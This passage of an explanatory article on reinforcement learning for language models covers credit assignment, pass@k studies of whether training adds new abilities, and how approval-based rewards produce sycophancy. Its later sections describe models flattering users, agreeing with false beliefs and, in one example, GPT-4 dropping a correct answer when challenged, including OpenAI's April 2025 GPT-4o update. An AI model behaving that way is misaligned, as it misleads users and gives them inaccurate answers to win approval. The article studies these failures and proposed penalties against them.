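Even an accurate verdict doesn't show which actions caused the success or failure. Working that out is called credit assignment. GRPO skips this step and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is tolerable for a short answer. But agents' tasks can be much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test of programming agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. At that length, one bad command can make training penalize dozens of sensible actions. Averaging over many attempts can still correct this, since sensible actions will also appear in successful attempts, but training then needs more attempts.

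Sometimes no number of logged attempts can show whether an action helps. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half its tasks, depending on a condition that the log doesn't record, and every task succeeds. The restarts may have been necessary in those tasks and would have been harmless in the others, in which case restarting helps on average. Or they may have been unnecessary in those tasks and would have made the others fail, in which case restarting hurts on average. The log would be the same either way. Zhang proves a general version of this result. The remedy is to restore the exact situation, try the other action and compare the outcomes, which a company can do with a simulated computer but not with a user.

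Another approach is to score each step separately. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that feedback on the steps of mathematical solutions worked better than feedback on final answers once there was enough of it. But *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder if the data covers the relevant behaviour well. The proof still allows it to be harder by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 10,000 for an agent that takes 100 steps, so the practical difference could be large.

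A stronger model can also score every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess and being told only who won. It compares this method to having a teacher grade each move. In one example, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for them melting. The teacher model gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong approach. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier words.

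To measure the benefit, the researchers trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same starting model. The copy caught up with the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original training, and used 50 to 100 times less computing. This shows how much of the computing used in reinforcement learning is due to sparse feedback. The first round of training still needs that computing, because the teacher has to find the better strategy by trial and error.

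Written feedback can provide some of the same detail without a stronger teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used self-distillation, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did, but with error messages in place of users' replies. The method scored 48.8% on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. Adhinarta and colleagues got weaker results from a similar method on new programming problems, so similar gains shouldn't be expected everywhere.

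Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether a written critique teaches a model more than being told its answer is right or wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce, on its first try, the kind of answer it gave after a critique. On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, this raised accuracy from 6% to 80%, compared with 37% for GRPO. The advantage was much smaller on the competition problems of MATH500, where the method reached 55% and GRPO 53%. The method did worse on both when they replaced each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect.

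The critiques came from a model with 235 billion weights, nearly 30 times as many as the model being trained, so they could contain knowledge that the smaller model lacked as well as point out its mistakes. A user who writes "this is wrong" provides about as much information as the one-sentence verdict did. An explanation of the mistake is closer to the full critique.

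## Can training teach a model what its starting version could not do?

A model that learns only from verdicts of right or wrong is never shown a solution, so it has to find every better answer among its own attempts. The reweighting formula only redistributes probability among answers the starting model can already give. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether real training has the same limit.

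Nearly all of those experiments use mathematics and code, where a verifier can check the answers. If a chatbot trained on heart reactions gets more of them, users may just like its tone, and it is hard to tell whether the model has learned to do anything new. A verifier removes most of that doubt, and it takes little enough compute to check thousands of attempts at one problem. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is close to a best case for learning from verdicts, so if accurate verdicts can't teach a model something, users' noisy clicks probably can't either. Users could still supply missing knowledge in words.

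### Counting the problems a model can solve

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k with a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all, given a lot of tries. Training can move the two in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

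| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@128 | about 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate as the starting model, but it no longer solves problem B. The starting model had a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 128 attempts.

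Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

When both models get many attempts at each problem (large k), the starting model should catch up if training has only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, but the trained model should stay ahead if it has learned to solve new ones.

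### The starting model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and the tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME, an American competition. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

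The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

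The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps mostly improved accuracy on the training problems. By the end, pass@256 on new problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

The choice of algorithm made little difference among the six that Yue and colleagues tried, though one finished slightly above the starting model on pass@256. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although the penalty might seem a good way to preserve the starting model's variety.

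On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model hadn't, but failed to solve four that the starting model had.

Distillation had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above the starting model at every k. Those solutions contained methods the smaller model could copy.

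### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's average score can stay the same when it learns to solve ten problems and forgets how to solve ten others. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted gains and losses problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. They tested mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and puzzles.

| Trained model | Solved by both versions | Gained by training | Lost by training |
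|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion weights | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of this turnover is chance. A problem that a model solves once in 8,000 attempts could easily go unsolved if the researchers repeated the test. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it might explain 23 against 16 but not 175 against 48.

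These counts leave out most of what training achieved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, an improvement that a user who asks once would notice. But the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the puzzle counts as neither a gain nor a loss. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%.

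Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, by imitating solutions and by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, scoring 41% against 36% for imitation. With 256 attempts, imitation reached 67%, the starting model 63%, and reinforcement learning 55%. Training could therefore broaden this model's coverage when it had solutions to copy.

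*What Broke & Why* (2026) also concludes, from tests that autumn, that training "does not expand" what a model can do. In its run on Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That is a small change to support such a strong conclusion. On a 30-problem test such as AIME, the fall in pass@64 would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

Better evidence comes from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved each within 64 attempts, and about a quarter of its attempts were correct. Most of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

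### Did the starting model just guess?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A starting model might therefore catch up with the trained model at large k (many tries per problem) without working out a solution.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had a smaller language model check each solution several times. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for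 every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound attempts have an average advantage of 0.49 and flawed ones −0.21, so training makes sound reasoning more likely.

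That argument holds only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time. If none of its attempts use sound reasoning, training has none to reinforce. The argument also fails if a faulty shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does.

Lucky guesses can't account for everything Yue and colleagues found. They read the starting model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, they found one for five of six clear cases. The starting models also caught up on programming, where guessing a program that passes all its tests is nearly impossible. The new measure also depends on a fallible judge, which might reject correct but untidy solutions from a starting model. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two other mathematics tests, the advantage was less apparent, and on Minerva there was none.

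Even if the AIME gap is real, it shows only that the starting model produced sound solutions to some problems in fewer than roughly one in a thousand attempts. It may still have been able to produce them.

### When more training stops helping

Falling pass@k can also hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its success rate is probably near 1 in 8, which makes its pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. The training can still narrow the range of approaches the model tries on other problems.

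*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses in such training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems and tested it on Minerva and OlympiadBench. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in the run, the model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

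The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. The model had no correct attempts to copy, so the benefit presumably came from making failed approaches less likely, which made other approaches more likely. Part of the decline in earlier studies may therefore come from training mostly on problems the model could already solve.

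### Training at the edge of competence

Nobody outside the companies that built Qwen and Llama knows exactly what their pretraining data contained, so a solution that seems new after reinforcement learning may have already been in that data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models of 100 million weights from scratch on word problems generated by a program. A problem might ask for the number of animals in a zoo. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it.

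Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The starting model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, given 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from different ranges of operation counts. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems like those in pretraining, every version of the training improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's edge of competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Training on problems far beyond that range gave much weaker results because the model had too few successes to learn from.

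A second experiment tested whether skills would carry over to a new setting, such as from animals in zoos to teachers in schools. Pretraining included problems of every length in the first setting but only the simplest ones, if any, in the second. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer the skill. With 1%, the trained model could solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting. The starting model needed some familiarity with basic problems in that setting, but not examples of hard ones.

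This is one reason developers add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model still learns to predict text, but the text is closer to its later tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained several models with the same total computing budget, split differently between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems requiring 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning worked better on those requiring 15 to 20. Mid-training seems to make correct attempts common enough for rewards to reinforce, and reinforcement learning then builds on them.

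### Combining skills the model already has

A 15-operation problem uses the same kinds of operations as a 10-operation problem, but the model has to learn to carry out more of them in sequence. Several studies have tested this more directly by teaching a model skills separately and then checking whether reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, without showing it how to apply one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills, even though it had never practised combining them. Yuan and colleagues report that ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

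*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts about invented people. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor, a model had to read in the prompt who the editor was, then recall the partner and the partner's occupation from training. A model trained to imitate answers to such combined questions scored 90% on familiar types of question but only 18% when a question involved a kind of relationship missing from the training questions. A model that first learned reading and recall separately, and then had reinforcement learning on combined questions, did much better on the unfamiliar ones. It also stayed ahead of its starting version when each had 512 attempts at a question. When the starting version had instead learned by imitating answers to combined questions, it caught up with the version given reinforcement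 learning by about 32 attempts.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes another controlled test, which used rules for rewriting strings of symbols. The trained model solved new problems that its starting version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Other results are much less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of them together. They also scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Training on combined tasks may be the better choice. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that it also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough to teach the combination.

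*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues more directly. Its model could already do each individual step, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement unless the model had first been given some worked examples of two-problem chains. With those examples, training extended the skill to the longer chains.

### Qu's three cases

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests that many of these results differ because the starting models did. Qu proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning begins, how often the model produces a complete correct solution and whether it can carry out each step when told which step to do.

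| Case | Complete solutions | Individual steps | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Fairly common | Reliable | Rare successes become reliable; pass@1 rises most |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Reliable | New combinations, if any attempt succeeds |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | Missing or unreliable | Little, until the model learns the missing skill in another way |

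Most of the tests by Yue and colleagues would belong to the first case, and the experiments with f and g to the second.

To test the idea, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Qu gave small models different lessons beforehand, then trained them all with GRPO to carry out sequences of two to four operations. The table shows pass@64 on new problems, before and after GRPO:

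| Lessons before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.50 |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 0.18 → 0.48 | 0.63 → 0.99 |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| F only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.03 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.24 |

The second row shows that knowing both skills isn't enough. Qwen could perform F and G perfectly, but it never combined them correctly, so GRPO had nothing to reward. Gemma also scored zero on the test problems before training, but it improved because it had solved a few of the training problems. Its training logs show that it solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to start learning.

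The models in the last row fit the framework less well. They still failed almost every time Qu asked them to perform G on its own, but they could sometimes use it within a sequence, and GRPO made them much better at that. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't. The evidence that this rate is predictive is much stronger. Cheng and colleagues' successful model also fits the pattern, since it answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning.

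*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result with sequences of four string operations. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A warm-up on combined examples brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the total training tokens.

### A practical limit

Since a correct solution almost never has a probability of exactly zero, the difficulty is getting it to appear during training:

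| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of any success in 16 attempts | Chance of any success in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.05% |

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a company that samples 16 attempts per problem would see about one success in 625 groups. In GRPO, the model would learn nothing from the other 624. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the central weakness of standard training, because the problems that most need a new approach provide no signal. However, when only one of the 16 attempts is correct, GRPO gives it a large advantage, about 3.9.

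Training on easier problems can also help a model solve a harder one. Suppose a solution needs four steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then gets all four right once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model solves the whole problem once in 16 attempts, and a group of 16 attempts has a 64% chance of including a success. The model now solves the problem regularly without having learned any new step. This would explain why training at the edge of competence helped with problems beyond it, and why the choice of prompts matters so much.

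Rare successes are harder to learn from when a model trains on live user interactions. Each request usually gets one response, so a solution with a 1-in-10,000 chance would appear about once in 10,000 similar requests. The user who received it would also have to recognise that it was right. A company can search for such solutions much more easily in simulated tasks where a verifier checks the answers.

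### Longer training and agents

If the limit is practical, more training and more attempts should raise it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes two such approaches. ProRL extends reinforcement learning to thousands of updates, and BroRL samples more attempts per prompt. Yue and colleagues had already seen a small benefit from raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32, though the starting model still overtook the trained one.

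ProRL's results are mixed. The 48 gains and 175 losses that Wu and colleagues counted all came from ProRL, so longer training didn't prevent a net loss. But 39 of the 48 gains were on non-mathematical tasks, which the starting model had probably practiced less. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL still outperformed its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

Agents may have more to gain, because their tasks involve many steps that can each go wrong. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied how many attempts a model had and how many times it could use its tools in each one. The trained agent's lead grew with more attempts, unlike in most of the mathematics tests. Yet the study attributes this to reweighting, in which training favoured strategies that the starting model already had, and mainly improved how the agent used the information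 it found. As in the four-step example, ordinary improvements at several steps could together produce whole solutions that the starting model almost never completed.

Larger models are harder to assess. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of reinforcement learning has kept most studies to models with at most 32 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models have. A larger starting model can also solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives training more successes to reward but makes it harder to prove that anything the trained model does is new. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described it as debated whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

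## Why does training on approval produce flattery?

The verdicts in most of the mathematics and coding experiments were accurate, so training on them made correct answers more common. People's approval is a less reliable reward. People often like to hear that they are right, so some of the errors in their ratings favor agreement. A model trained on approval may learn to agree with mistaken users or to praise work that doesn't deserve it, which researchers call sycophancy. Random errors in ratings tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a consistent preference for agreement doesn't, so collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove it.

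### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

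In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but accepts that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

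OpenAI's update combined a new reward based on user ratings with fresher data and a change in how the model used its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI hasn't published the weights on its rewards or a comparison with the same update without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

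Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no specific test for it in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model because of the favourable test results, and later said this was the wrong call.

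The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward. A model that had learned to put approval ahead of accuracy would tend to do well in the test. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over problems with personality or honesty even when the A/B results are good.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

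Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how training can amplify a bias in people's ratings. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. It can't, but a sycophantic model tells the user they are basically right.

Suppose the starting model agrees with this mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. The reweighting formula then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5η):

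| Optimisation pressure, η | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

At η = 4, the model favours agreement more strongly than the raters did. They chose the correction in 38 of every 100 comparisons, but the trained model gives it only 24 times in 100. The raters' choices determine how much more reward the agreeing answer gets. Training then maximises reward, limited by the KL penalty, rather than matching the raters' split.

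The general result covers any number of possible responses. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the chance of agreement is

P(agree under π*) − P(agree under π0) = Cov(A, exp(η·r)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is taken over the starting model's responses. Training increases sycophancy when the covariance is positive, meaning that responses that agree tend to have larger values of exp(η·r) than those that don't, and reduces it when the covariance is negative.

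Under π*, the chance of agreement is the average of A·exp(η·r) over the starting model's responses, divided by Z, which is the average of exp(η·r) over the same responses. Subtracting the starting model's chance of agreement therefore leaves the average of A·exp(η·r) minus the product of the averages of A and exp(η·r), all divided by Z. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of A and exp(η·r).

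Since A is either 0 or 1, the covariance simplifies to

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(η·r) among its agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average among the others. In the muscle example at η = 2, with a reward of 0.5 for agreement and 0 for correction, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Z is 1.52, so the chance of agreement rises by 0.24, from 30% to 54%.

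The effect also depends on p, the probability that the starting model agrees with the mistake. If p is zero, training has nothing to amplify, however much the raters like agreement. If p is 1 in 1,000, the same raters and a pressure of 4 raise the rate of agreement only to about 7 in 1,000. The dependence on π0 that can keep training from finding a correct answer can therefore also keep it from reinforcing a bad one. The ideal formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to agree on matters of taste might make it agree more often on matters of fact.

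### Rewards that pull the other way

Strong optimisation may reduce agreement even if agreement earns a higher reward on average. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1. Nine out of ten corrections earn 0, but the tenth is unusually clear and tactful and earns 5, so corrections average 0.5. If 30% of answers agree at first, training at η = 0.2 raises agreement slightly, to 31%. Training at η = 1 lowers it to 7%, because the weight exp(η·r) is then much larger for the tactful corrections than for other answers. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when corrections earn more on average, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally charming. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

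Companies also combine several rewards, and the weight given to each can determine whether training encourages flattery. Suppose a company's main reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.6 lower than a correction, while users' ratings score it 1.0 higher. With weights of 0.8 for the main reward and 0.2 for the ratings, agreement scores 0.28 lower overall, and training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the same user ratings, agreement scores 0.04 higher, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's description of a weakened primary reward fits this pattern.

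### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

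The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many weights as the smallest. The truthful responses had the higher reward on most prompts, so a reward model can be biased towards flattery without rewarding it more on every prompt.

The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted the effects of optimisation. They used best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. A larger N has a similar effect to a larger η. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased where it had favoured correction. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

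The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in warmth or confidence as well as content, and those differences may have affected the reward models' scores. The largest reward model had only 7 billion weights, and companies may use much bigger ones.

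### Do raters prefer to hear that they are right?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in the data that companies were using at the time. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. In one conversation, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3, tested in the same way, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

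The researchers then had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected annotators' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of annotators' preferences. Annotators also tended to favor truthful responses. Each feature had a small effect, at most about 6 percentage points.

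But optimisation can amplify a bias of 6 points enough to matter. If raters preferred agreement 56% of the time, the reward gap would be 0.24, and a model that initially agreed with a mistake 30% of the time would do so 53% of the time at η = 4. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. Both results are consistent with the theorem, since whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the prompt and on which responses the model already gives.

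A larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), complicates the claim that people reward flattery. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge both whether users' claims were valid and how far responses endorsed them. They applied this to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and to Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries.

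| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

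Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable because it was for agreement with true claims. The most worrying result is in the last row, where Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured responses that endorsed mistaken views about morality or relationships. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred responses that did not.

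A reward model can learn to favor flattery even when users' preferences are reasonable. If most users in a dataset are right, the model can predict their choices fairly well by giving higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it may then reward agreement with users who are wrong, much as Meta's heart predictor learned to reward the word "bye".

Who rates the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second problem should be worst when users rate the answers to their own questions, as they do with a thumbs-up. A user who believes that muscle turns into fat then rates the correction, whereas an independent annotator might not share that belief.

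This is still a conjecture. It fits the strong preference for agreement on moral matters among Chatbot Arena's users, who also vote on answers to their own questions. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF rated their own conversations too, and their preference for agreement on moral matters was much weaker. The datasets also differ in subjects, instructions and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

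### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = (1/η) · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the muscle example this comes to 0.5, the same as the reward gap. Subtracting it makes the two kinds of answer equally rewarding, and the trained model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, as it did at the start.

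Many other changes would prevent an increase, such as not training the model at all. The researchers prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, their penalty gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from what ordinary training would produce. If people also reward clarity, the model can still learn to be clearer, both when it agrees and when it doesn't. But the penalty only keeps sycophancy from increasing, so a starting model that is already sycophantic stays that way.

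To apply the penalty, a company must know that the user's belief is false. Otherwise the training would also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. The company can check the belief in the question about muscle, but this is much harder if someone asks whether they were right to leave a wedding early. A company that can identify false beliefs could also reward correct answers directly, which might lower sycophancy below its starting level.

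The company also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A response can support a mistaken view without saying so, for example by presenting only the evidence in its favour. If the detector misses this, training may replace open agreement with this subtler kind. Shapira and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest several detectors, including another language model or a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activity.

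They derived their minimal penalty but didn't test it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation. A single value for all prompts is more practical, but it only keeps the average constant, so sycophancy could still rise on some questions and fall on others.

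### Sycophancy from earlier training

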